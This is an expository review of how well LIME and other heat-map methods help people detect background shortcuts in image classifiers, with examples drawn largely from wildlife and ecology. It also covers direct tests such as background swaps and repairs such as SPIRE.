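The best-known test is in the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Google's Inception network as far as its first max-pooling layer and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on that layer's output. Features from this early layer mostly describe colours and edges, so the classifier was unlikely to learn to recognise a wolf's face. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

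Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without LIME maps, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky on snow, which it called a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME maps and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background, and the majority judgment counted.

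| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students mentioned snow only after seeing the maps. But 12 had already suspected it from ten photographs, two of which the classifier got wrong, so this shortcut was fairly easy to guess. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted it, and the snow was visible in the pictures.

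The students also answered the same questions twice, and some might have thought of snow the second time even without the maps. A second group that saw the photographs again without maps would have shown how many. More seriously, none of the students saw a sound classifier. If LIME maps lower trust in good classifiers just as much as in bad ones, this experiment couldn't reveal it.

The same paper includes a comparison for text but not for photographs. Crowd workers saw explanations from the two newsgroup classifiers side by side and were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages.

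### Predicting the classifier's answers

A stricter test of understanding is whether people can predict a classifier's output for new photographs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for three such tasks and analysed the answers of about 240 participants per task. Each participant completed three rounds, studying five photographs with the classifier's outputs and then predicting its outputs for seven new ones.

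Some groups also saw heat maps from one of six attribution methods while studying. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps of eye-catching areas that had nothing to do with the classifier. Nobody saw maps while predicting. The six methods did not include LIME. The most similar was occlusion, which covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the class score changes. The table shows the average share of correct predictions for four of the methods and the two comparison groups.

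| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Two plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

The husky and wolf task used photographs similar to those in the 2016 experiment and another classifier that relied on the background. The classifier misidentified half the animals in the task, so a participant who named the correct animal every time would have scored 50%. Occlusion, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad all significantly improved participants' predictions. The unrelated maps did not, so the improvement didn't come merely from having a map.

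These participants found a visible shortcut without knowing beforehand what it was, but they had some help. A practice session taught them to work out a classifier's rule from heat maps, and people have reason to suspect a classifier that is wrong half the time. A biologist whose classifier is right 95% of the time gets far fewer hints that something is wrong.

In the second task, a network distinguished the leaves of two plant families that people can't separate by shape. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant improvements, but occlusion and Grad-CAM did not. Colin and colleagues suggest that the network used the leaf's veins or margin, which are too fine for the coarse maps that occlusion and Grad-CAM produce. LIME's regions are usually coarse too, so LIME would probably also reveal a snowy background better than the teeth along a leaf's edge.

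No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues attribute this to maps showing where the evidence is but not what it is. Maps also helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, which supports their explanation. Three tasks are too few to rule out other causes, but the result is discouraging for anyone using maps to check how a classifier separates similar species.

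The methods' scores on the deletion test, a common test of faithfulness, did not predict which ones helped people. Some of the methods that did best on it were among the least helpful.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, included LIME in a test with a planted shortcut. They placed every bird in their collection on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

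They made LIME maps with 50 regions and 1,000 perturbed images, and compared them with two reference masks. The first mask gives all the weight to the background. The second is LIME's map of the empty background, minus the area where the animal would be. They measured agreement using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns of light and dark and is 1 for identical images.

Across 190 pictures, LIME's average similarity was 0.59 to the first mask and 0.88 to the second. The 15 methods tested ranged from 0.06 to 0.70 on the first and from 0.78 to 0.98 on the second. The first mask is a harsh standard because it gives equal weight to the whole background, even if the network relies on only part of it. The score of 0.88 means that LIME's map of the background changed little when an animal was added, as one would expect if the network did not use the animal.

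Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify this shortcut. However, they compare the similarity scores only with those for random noise, which are practically zero, and report none for a network that used the animals. A map from such a network might also score much higher than noise, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.59 or 0.88 is due to the shortcut.

In the same paper, 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, judged whether a classifier of ten dog breeds was ready for sale. They saw photographs with the classifier's predictions and heat maps, and rated its readiness from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from three gradient-based methods, not from LIME. One version of the classifier was sound, and another had been trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon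 for the beagle.

| Method | Sound, median | Sound, mean | Flawed, median | Flawed, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

Participants did not firmly reject the flawed classifier, which used backgrounds to identify breeds. For each method, most of the people who rated this classifier said that the map did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, its average rating was slightly higher than the sound classifier's. People were much more decisive about a classifier trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. The classifier that used backgrounds probably named most breeds correctly, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones.

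The results for the other two methods are more encouraging than this summary suggests. Ratings for the flawed classifier were 1.5 points lower with the plain gradient and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad. But the photographs differed as well as the maps, and a chihuahua against plain blue sky may have looked odd enough by itself to lower the rating.

### When the shortcut is unknown

In these experiments, the researchers knew what the shortcut was and usually showed people photographs that contained it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked what happens when the person checking the classifier doesn't know what to look for.

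They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. As a shortcut, they added a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class in each collection. They counted a network as flawed if adding the shortcut to pictures of other classes nearly always switched the prediction to the shortcut's class, which directly tests whether the network relies on the shortcut. They then made heat maps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, another gradient-based method, but did not test LIME.

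Three measures, all based on SSIM, summarise the results:

- The known-shortcut measure takes pictures that contain the shortcut and compares the flawed network's maps with a mask of the shortcut alone. A high value means that the maps point to the shortcut.
- The cause-for-concern measure takes pictures without the shortcut and compares the flawed network's maps with a sound network's. A high value means that the flawed network's maps look normal.
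- The false-alarm measure takes pictures with the shortcut and makes the same comparison between the two networks. A high value means that the sound network's maps look like those of a flawed one. A variant compares the sound network's maps directly with the mask of the shortcut.

The results for dog breeds were as follows:

| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
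|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known shortcut | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Tag, sound network against mask | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Blur, known shortcut | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

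The flawed network's maps matched the tag well, but so did the maps of the sound network, which didn't use the tag. With the plain gradient, the sound network's maps matched it slightly better (0.76 against 0.71). Anyone who saw the tag highlighted on such a map could wrongly conclude that the network depended on it. The blur hardly showed on the maps, even when a network relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut, but the cause-for-concern values only partly support this. By their own rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the flawed network's maps differed from the sound network's on ordinary pictures. But two sound networks trained separately might differ by as much, and someone with only one network has no second map to compare.

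Their user study is closer to the practical situation. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. One of two randomly assigned groups learned in advance that the classifier might depend on a shortcut. The study tested SmoothGrad maps and two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as a tag, that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale from 1 to 5.

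| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Flawed, not warned | Sound, warned | Flawed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants did not reject the flawed classifier, whichever explanation they saw. SmoothGrad maps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. TCAV requires someone to think of the right concept first, so it can't help find a shortcut that nobody suspects.

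Adebayo and colleagues advise making heat maps of pictures that contain the suspected shortcut and explaining the class that the shortcut favours. This is easy to do with LIME. For example, a biologist who suspects that a network associates snow with Arctic foxes could take a photograph of a hare in snow and explain the network's score for Arctic fox, even if the network correctly answers "hare".

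### How far the results apply to LIME

LIME can't show that a classifier went wrong because a shortcut was missing, since it can hide snow in a picture but not add it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows the same problem with Grad-CAM. The researchers added a red patch to training pictures of sheep, and the classifier learned to rely on the patch and then mistook a sheep without it for a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that photograph couldn't show the missing patch. The researchers found the cause by identifying the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction and mapping which parts of them mattered.

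A shortcut that is always in the same place can be an exception. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner of the picture. On pictures without the square, the strongest point still fell in that corner in 92% of Grad-CAM maps and 56% of gradient-based saliency maps. LIME might find the empty corner if the fill were white, because hiding the corner would then create the square and raise the score for "car", giving the region a negative coefficient. With a mean-colour fill, LIME would probably miss it. The author knew which corner to look at in this test, and the textbook cautions that such tools help only people who know to check.

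The false alarms are less likely to carry over to LIME. Gradient-based maps can highlight a tag simply because it has sharp edges, especially with guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 to be almost unaffected by the weights in a network's upper layers. LIME should give the tag a small coefficient if the network is sound, because hiding the tag then barely changes the class score. LIME has other sources of false alarms, though, such as fills that confuse the network when they replace hidden regions and displays that always mark five regions.

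LIME would probably have as much trouble with a blurred background as the gradient methods did. It fills a region with its mean colour, which is perfectly smooth, so the fill may preserve the feature the network responds to, as it does with snow. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, met a similar problem in networks with no planted shortcuts. They used LIME, Grad-CAM and pixel masking on networks that predict how authentic people will find an image. Networks in the VGG family had mainly tracked overall image quality, which isn't confined to any region, and this limited what could be learned from their maps.

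Unlike the gradient methods, LIME also depends on how the image is divided into regions. In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues examined the segmentation step of a different method, ACE. That step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. If LIME's segmentation did no better, the tag would often share a region with part of the dog, and the heat map would make it seem that the network uses the dog.

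It is harder to say how people would have done with LIME maps in the two user studies. LIME outlines whole regions, which are easier to recognise than the scattered dots of a gradient map, and the students in the husky experiment did notice the snow. But the connection between wolves and snow is obvious once someone points to the snow. A reader who hasn't considered that the date stamp might matter could overlook it on either kind of map.

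### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that heat maps are ineffective for unknown shortcuts. They first object to the measures. In a toy example, perfect heat maps scored 1.00 on the known-shortcut measure and pure noise scored 0.97, while both scored about 0.99 or more on the other two measures. SSIM values therefore depend heavily on the kind of map and have no fixed meaning. The objection also applies to LIME's scores of 0.59 and 0.88 in the 2020 paper.

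They propose training a second classifier, here called the detector, to tell from a heat map whether the network behind it is flawed. The score is the detector's accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested this on pictures of simple shapes with three shortcuts: a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The heat maps came from integrated gradients, not LIME. For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed networks and 100 sound ones, then trained the detector on the maps from 70 of each and tested it on the maps from the other 30 of each.

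The table gives the detector's accuracy on all pictures, then on the hardest ones, which have no shortcut and belong to a class whose training pictures never had one.

| Shortcut | Flat shapes, all | Flat shapes, hardest | 3D shapes, all | 3D shapes, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

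On the 3D shapes, the detector was almost always right even when Cardozo and colleagues could see no sign of the shortcut on the maps. Learning a shortcut evidently changed the networks in ways that affected maps of unrelated pictures.

This result is good evidence that the maps contain more information than people can see. It is weaker evidence that they can expose an unknown shortcut, because the detector had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same shortcut. A biologist usually has one network and no collection of flawed copies. The experiment doesn't show whether a detector trained on stripes would recognise a network that relies on snow.

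LIME maps may also contain fewer of these traces. A LIME map has perhaps 60 coefficients, each with some sampling error, while integrated gradients gives a value for every pixel. Cardozo and colleagues suggest a similar reason why another method they tested, which describes each picture with only a few concepts, gave weaker results.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies measure whether people like or trust an explanation, not whether it helps them find a flaw. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps on whether they would trust the classification "based on this explanation". A high rating means the map is persuasive, but a map from a flawed classifier could be just as persuasive.

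Participants in other studies learn beforehand what kind of flaw to expect. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people looked for faulty concepts in two image classifiers. Their instructions began with the story of a classifier that associates wolves with snow. Doing well at this task wouldn't show that they would have suspected the background without the story.

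*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested LIME and four other explanation visualisation tools on biased models that did not classify photographs. The better people without expertise understood these models, the less they trusted them, mostly because they noticed the bias. Trust also fell in the husky experiment. However, redesigning the visualisation so that people perceived less bias could raise their trust, even when their comprehension remained high. Changing the colours or labels could therefore make people trust a species classifier more without improving it.

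Extra information can have a similar effect. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment in which adding material such as accuracy statistics to explanations led people to support models that discriminated strongly by race or gender. The experiment did not involve photographs, but papers on species classifiers often print a LIME map beside a high test accuracy. Readers may then trust the classifier because of its accuracy and think the map justifies that trust.

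### Maps on the background and maps on the animal

A heat map is more informative when it marks the background than when it marks the animal. A marked background gives the user something specific to change and test, such as the snow. If the map marks the animal, the classifier may still be relying on a shortcut, because several kinds of shortcut would produce the same map.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 species classifiers rely heavily on the background. Suppose also that LIME marks the background for 12 of these 20 and for 12 of the other 80.

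| | Flawed | Sound | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any map | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Map marks the background | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Map marks only the animal | 8 | 68 | 11% |

A heat map that marks the background raises the chance that the classifier is flawed from 20% to 50%. That justifies a test, but rejecting the classifier on this evidence alone would be wrong half the time. A map that marks only the animal lowers the chance to 11%. The map is even less informative if LIME rarely shows the shortcut. Suppose LIME marks the background for only 4 of the 20 flawed classifiers, perhaps because the fill it uses to hide regions looks like snow. Then 16 of the 84 classifiers whose maps mark only the animal are flawed. That is 19%, almost the same as the 20% expected without a map.

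Making more heat maps with the same fill for hidden regions may only repeat the errors that fill causes. A more useful check would vary both the photographs and the fill, and include animals on unusual backgrounds.

The shortcut can also be on the animal. If most of the wolves in a collection are captive and wear ear tags, a network may learn the tag, and a map that marks the head will look reassuring even though the network isn't using the wolf's own features. Weight on the background is not always a flaw, depending on where people will use the classifier. Naturalists use habitat too, and a classifier that associates plovers with beaches may work well on the coast.

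Combining many heat maps can help find shortcuts that appear in only a small fraction of photographs. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each photograph into meaningful parts and lists the average weight on each part in a table. In its experiments, the tables exposed such shortcuts, including some that barely affected accuracy. The user has to notice an odd entry in the table but doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance.

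A biologist could also average LIME's coefficients for snow, water, vegetation and feeders over several hundred photographs, separately for each species. This would be one way to compare regions across photographs, a problem that Ribeiro and colleagues left open. If feeders raised the score for one finch much more than for the others, that would be worth testing. The averages could only cover things that the segmentation program recognises, so they might include feeders but not blur.

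## Testing a suspected shortcut directly

If a heat map highlights snow or water, a sensible first step is to check whether such regions get weight in many photographs. The biologist can then alter these regions and measure how the predictions change.

### Looking for a pattern in many photographs

The background share measures how much of a map's positive weight lies off the animal:

background share = positive coefficients on the background / all positive coefficients

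The user needs an outline of each animal, image regions that don't cross that outline, and a fill that contrasts with the background. SP-LIME, LIME's method for picking representative examples, doesn't help here because it can't match regions between photographs.

Bent and colleagues recommend comparing maps across species, sites and types of error, and also across conditions such as season, time of day and snow cover. An invented comparison might look like this:

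| Photographs | Average background share |
|---|---|
| Red foxes, correctly identified | 24% |
| Arctic foxes, correctly identified | 41% |
| Red foxes that the classifier called Arctic foxes | 63% |

If most of the mistakes in the last row come from two cameras on snowy slopes, snow is a good suspect.

The differences between groups matter more than the percentages, because sampling error alone produces a background share above zero. Suppose 40 background regions have no effect and each coefficient has a standard error of 0.013. About half of the coefficients will be positive by chance, and these will add up to about 0.21. If the animal's coefficients total 0.60, the background share is 0.21/0.81, or 26%. Averaging ten runs of LIME lowers this share to about 10%.

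Groups can also differ for harmless reasons. If the Arctic foxes stood further from the camera, they might get less weight because they were small and hard to see.

### Removing the animal

If a classifier still answers "mallard" after someone has removed the duck from the picture, the surroundings are enough for that answer. The removal has to be thorough, though. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) examines programs that recognise individual jaguars by their coats. Blacking out the jaguar leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, which still shows the animal's pose and how the camera framed it. The researchers therefore fill the hole with generated background and calculate a ratio:

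BG/FG = mAP with only the background / mAP with only the jaguar

Here mAP (mean average precision) measures how well the program ranks pictures of the same jaguar above pictures of other jaguars. A low ratio means that the program ranks pictures poorly when it has only the background. The background may still influence the result when the jaguar is present.

The same limit applies to a test on harbor seals in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*. The researchers took 44 drone images in which a detector had found seals and replaced the seals with generated ice or water. The detector then found nothing in 36 of the 44. The researchers conclude that it relies on the shape of the seal and not on the context. The result does show that the surroundings alone were not enough for a detection in those 36 images, but a detector that needed both a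 seal and the ice around it would also have found nothing.

A related test is to train new models on backgrounds alone. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025) did this for recognising animal behaviour in videos. The background-only models reached at least 65% of the score of models trained on videos with the animals in them, and clearly beat a dummy classifier based only on how common each behaviour was. This test is useful before training starts because it measures how much a model could learn from the backgrounds in a collection, but it doesn't show whether a particular finished classifier uses them.

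### Swapping the background

The opposite test keeps the animal and changes the background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to do this with Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out birds onto pictures of land or water. The researchers replace each land background with water and each water background with land, leaving the bird's pixels unchanged. They choose the new background independently of the bird's class and take it from the same part of the dataset (training, validation or test). They avoid black or blurred backgrounds because the classifier was not trained on any.

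The seal researchers also swapped backgrounds. They pasted the seals from the 44 images onto 15 generated scenes each, making 660 pictures, and the detector missed the seals in only 42 of them (6.4%). However, it missed them in 31.8% of the beach scenes, 18.2% of the rocky ones and 15.9% of the winter ones, but in almost none of the offices and cities. A survey team needs to know the results for beaches and rocks, because harbor seals rest there. Adding more office scenes to the test would have lowered the average miss rate without changing those results. The cut-outs also included a rim of about three pixels of the original background, so the swap was not quite complete.

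Real photographs of animals in unusual places avoid these editing problems. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, researchers describe giving pictures of cows to a commercial recognition program in 2018. The program correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "beach" and not "cow". Such photographs can be scarce, and they may differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as the lighting or the animal's distance from the camera.

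### Adding the suspected signal

If a classifier has learned that water means "mallard", adding water to pictures of other birds should make it predict "mallard" more often. The spurious score, from Adebayo and colleagues, measures this effect. It uses images that lack the signal (water) and that the classifier doesn't assign to the linked class ("mallard"). The score is the share of these images that switch to the linked class when the signal is added.

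Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. They had deliberately planted strong signals, whereas a shortcut that a classifier learned from ordinary photographs could easily produce a score between those limits. The score is therefore more useful as a measurement than as a pass-or-fail test.

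In a hypothetical example, a biologist collects 200 photographs of birds on land, none of which the classifier calls a mallard, and randomly divides them into two groups of 100. She replaces the land around each bird with water in one group and with unrelated land in the other, using the same outlines and software for both. The classifier then calls the bird a mallard in 62 of the photographs with water and 9 of those with new land.

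The spurious score for water is 0.62, but not all of that is due to water. Pasting in any background removes the original one, leaves a cut edge around the bird and may create a mismatch in lighting. The control group, which uses unrelated land, shows how often these side effects alone make the network predict mallard. If land had switched 58 photographs, the editing would have been the likely cause, and the 62 switched by water would have been very weak evidence that the network relies on water.

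The difference is 0.62 − 0.09 = 0.53, or 53 percentage points. Its standard error is:

√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.09 × 0.91/100) ≈ 0.056

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from about 42 to 64 points, so water has a large effect on this classifier's answers.

This interval assumes that the photographs are independent. Suppose instead that each group came from its own ten cameras, with ten photographs per camera, and that results from the same camera had a correlation of 0.3. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the interval would run from about 32 to 74 points. The conclusion would still hold, but it might not if the difference were only 15 points. The number of water pictures the biologist uses also matters, because pasting in the same lake every time only tests the effect of that lake.

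The score measures whether adding water can produce the wrong answer, but not whether the classifier needs water to recognise a real mallard. To test that, she would put mallards on land, again with a control that moves them to other water. The result also doesn't show which property of water matters. It could be the ripples, the colour or a smooth surface, and she could test each separately.

### The harbor seal study

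*On Thin Ice*, published in October 2025, concerns detection instead of classification. Its model, a Faster R-CNN, finds harbor seals in drone images of Glacier Bay and gives each detection a confidence. The researchers compared LIME with two relatives of Grad-CAM on 76 test images:

| Method | Attribution ratio | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 48.8% | 92.4% |
| LayerCAM | 67.7% | 94.7% |
| HiResCAM | 58.6% | 69.7% |

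The attribution ratio is the share of the map's stronger pixels that lie inside the hand-drawn boxes around the seals. The hit rate is how often the map's strongest point lies inside a box. For LIME, this happened 122 times out of 132, partly because the researchers' version, like Det-LIME, weakens regions far from a detection before drawing the map. Even so, about half of the stronger pixels were outside the boxes.

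The researchers then tried to make the detections disappear. They selected the regions that touched a seal's box, sometimes including a narrow ring around it. They altered these regions one at a time, each time choosing the one that lowered the confidence most, and stopped when the confidence fell below 0.5 or after 80 steps. The flip rate is the share of detections lost this way.

| Edit | Flip rate | Average fall in confidence |
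|---|---|---|
| Mask of a constant background colour | 97% | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 80% | 0.87 |
| Blur | 21% | 0.27 |

They conclude that the detector relies on intact body contours and not on contextual shortcuts. The first part is reasonable, since masks and noise destroy the outline of a seal and a mild blur mostly preserves it. The second part doesn't follow, because every edit was on the seal or right beside it, and the detector might also have needed the ice farther away. A control would run the same search on an equally large patch of that ice. The case against a shortcut would be stronger if this rarely removed a detection, and stronger still if detections also survived replacing the ice with rock or open water.

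An appendix reports a flip rate of 100% for black masks and calls them more effective than the background-coloured ones. The 100% covers only the 40 of 76 images in which the procedure succeeded, so it isn't comparable with the 97%.

The false detections are more informative. Several were patches of black ice, one detected with a confidence of 0.58, and others were dark shapes in open water or at the edge of the image. In the example shown, all three kinds of map marked the black ice. The detector's box already showed where the ice was, so the maps added little about the location of the error. Bent and colleagues show a similar error and suggest that the patch has the same curve as a seal's body. This is a good hypothesis, and researchers could test it by straightening the edge of the ice while keeping the patch dark.

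The training data may have contributed to the error. The researchers had removed photographs without a seal on floating ice to avoid having too many empty scenes, but this also gave the detector fewer chances to learn that dark ice is not a seal. They suggest adding examples of black ice, which would address the error whether shape or darkness causes it.

### Testing at new locations

Shortcuts that depend on a particular camera's view should fail at other cameras. To test for them, developers keep every photograph from some cameras out of training, rather than a random share of photographs from every camera. Many published accuracies don't come from such a test. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector of UK mammals, acknowledges that all its results come from the same pool of data as the training images.

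*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) measured the difference in a network's performance between familiar and new locations. The researchers trained an Inception-v3 network on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs taken on other days at those locations and on photographs from nine new ones. Both test sets had a similar distribution of species.

| Input | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
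|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved the error rates at both familiar and new locations. But the error rate for cropped animals was still 2.4 times as high at new locations, so the background is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Differences in camera angle, lighting and distance from the animals may also contribute. Training on all of the available images instead of half added more photographs from the same places, but raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 83.0% to 83.4%.

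The gap persists with newer models. In *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on cropped animals from three regions of Japan. In Wakayama, the hardest region, the gap was 16 to 27 percentage points across four different networks, and training methods designed for new places did not close it. The Wakayama images came from video, while those from one of the other regions were photographs, so the place may not be the only cause.

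A recent classifier of African wildlife did much better. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested DeepFaune-SSA on three image collections from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were not used in its training. The system, which classifies crops from MegaDetector, named the species correctly in 90.1% of 27,678 images. Its macro-F1, a score that gives every species equal weight, was 0.902, compared with 0.991 for the classifier alone on held-out crops from the original collection. The lower score also counts animals that the detector missed, so the difference between the scores does not measure the effect of location alone.

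Accuracy was similar in desert (91.3%), savanna (89.4%) and woodland (89.7%), which Fergus takes as a sign that the model doesn't rely on the backgrounds of any one habitat. That is a fair reading, but accuracy would also be similar if the model used a shortcut that works in all three. For example, a classifier that used water to recognise hippos could do well in any country where hippos stay near water. Only a background swap, or photographs of hippos away from water, would reveal the shortcut.

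Poor accuracy on new images can mislead too. Two single-stage detectors that Fergus's group had trained on the same regional data were only about 55% accurate on the new images. The detectors found no animal in about a quarter of the images, which is a different problem from naming the wrong species because of the background. It helps to look at missed animals and wrong names separately before attributing the errors to a shortcut.

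Fergus calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole camera sites where the data identified them, which accounts for photographs from the same camera being similar. Checking for duplicates between the training and test images is just as important. In an earlier study of UK wildlife, Fergus found that 1,039 of 21,640 candidate test images (4.8%) were also in the training archive, and removed every sequence that contained one.

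Results for individual cameras are also worth reporting. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, without further training, on images from 546 camera traps. It was more than 90% accurate at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% accurate at another 162. Such differences can distort ecological results. In *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025) used two AI classifiers to estimate how much of Doñana National Park in Spain each kind of mammal occupied. Errors in these estimates varied in size and direction from place to place, especially for rarer animals. About 70% of one classifier's training images came from the study area, so this was not a test at new locations.

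### Repairing the classifier

The most direct fix is to collect the photographs that the training set lacks. For the mallard classifier, these would be mallards on land and other birds on water. Adding more mallards on water would only strengthen the link between water and the mallard label.

If such photographs are hard to get, edited ones can help. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, developed SPIRE, a method that finds and repairs shortcuts involving objects. One of their networks detected tennis rackets in 86.6% of the racket pictures that included people, but in only 41.2% of those that didn't. When they hid the people, the network's answer for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time. In one example, a gradient-based heat map suggested that the network wasn't using the person, yet the network stopped detecting the racket once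 the person was gone.

SPIRE repairs the training set by making the object and the shortcut independent of each other. The table shows how it would do this for a balanced set of 200 pictures, in which 90% of the pictures with people also contain a racket.

| Picture contains | Original | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 |
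| Neither | 90 | 90 |

SPIRE adds 80 edited pictures to each of the two small groups. Half come from removing an object from a picture that had both a person and a racket, and half from adding an object to a picture that had neither. This mixture also prevents a new shortcut. If every edited picture were a racket picture with a grey box over the person, the network could learn that grey boxes mean rackets. With SPIRE, only half of the pictures with a removed object contain a racket.

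Plumb and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They checked about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. After the repair, the difference in detection between pictures with and without the second object shrank by 14.2% on average, and the corresponding difference in false alarms shrank by 28.1%, so most of the problem remained. Average precision on balanced data rose only from 46.2 to 47.3.

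The repair worked much better on a single strong shortcut. One network relied on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets, and SPIRE raised its average precision on balanced data from 48.9 to 83.2. On the original data, where aeroplanes are a useful clue, average precision fell from 95.0 to 92.8. This kind of loss is to be expected and is not a sign that the repair failed.

The runway example is closer to the problem of species and backgrounds, because removing an aeroplane doesn't turn a runway into a street, just as replacing water doesn't turn a mallard into another bird. Here SPIRE can't fully break the link between the label and the traces of editing. Plumb and colleagues therefore measured these results on unedited photographs, where a network can't score well by recognising grey boxes.

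*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) presents a method that automatically swaps image backgrounds during training. The method assumes that the foreground alone determines the correct label. Where habitat is a useful clue, removing it may do more harm than good.

Retraining can also make a classifier worse. Jeon and colleagues retrained BioCLIP 2 on the photographs each camera had collected so far and tested it on later ones. Across the 20 cameras for which they list results, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. Some species had very few training examples, and both the animals and the backgrounds changed over time. Adjusting fewer of the model's weights and compensating for rare species raised the average to 82.2%.

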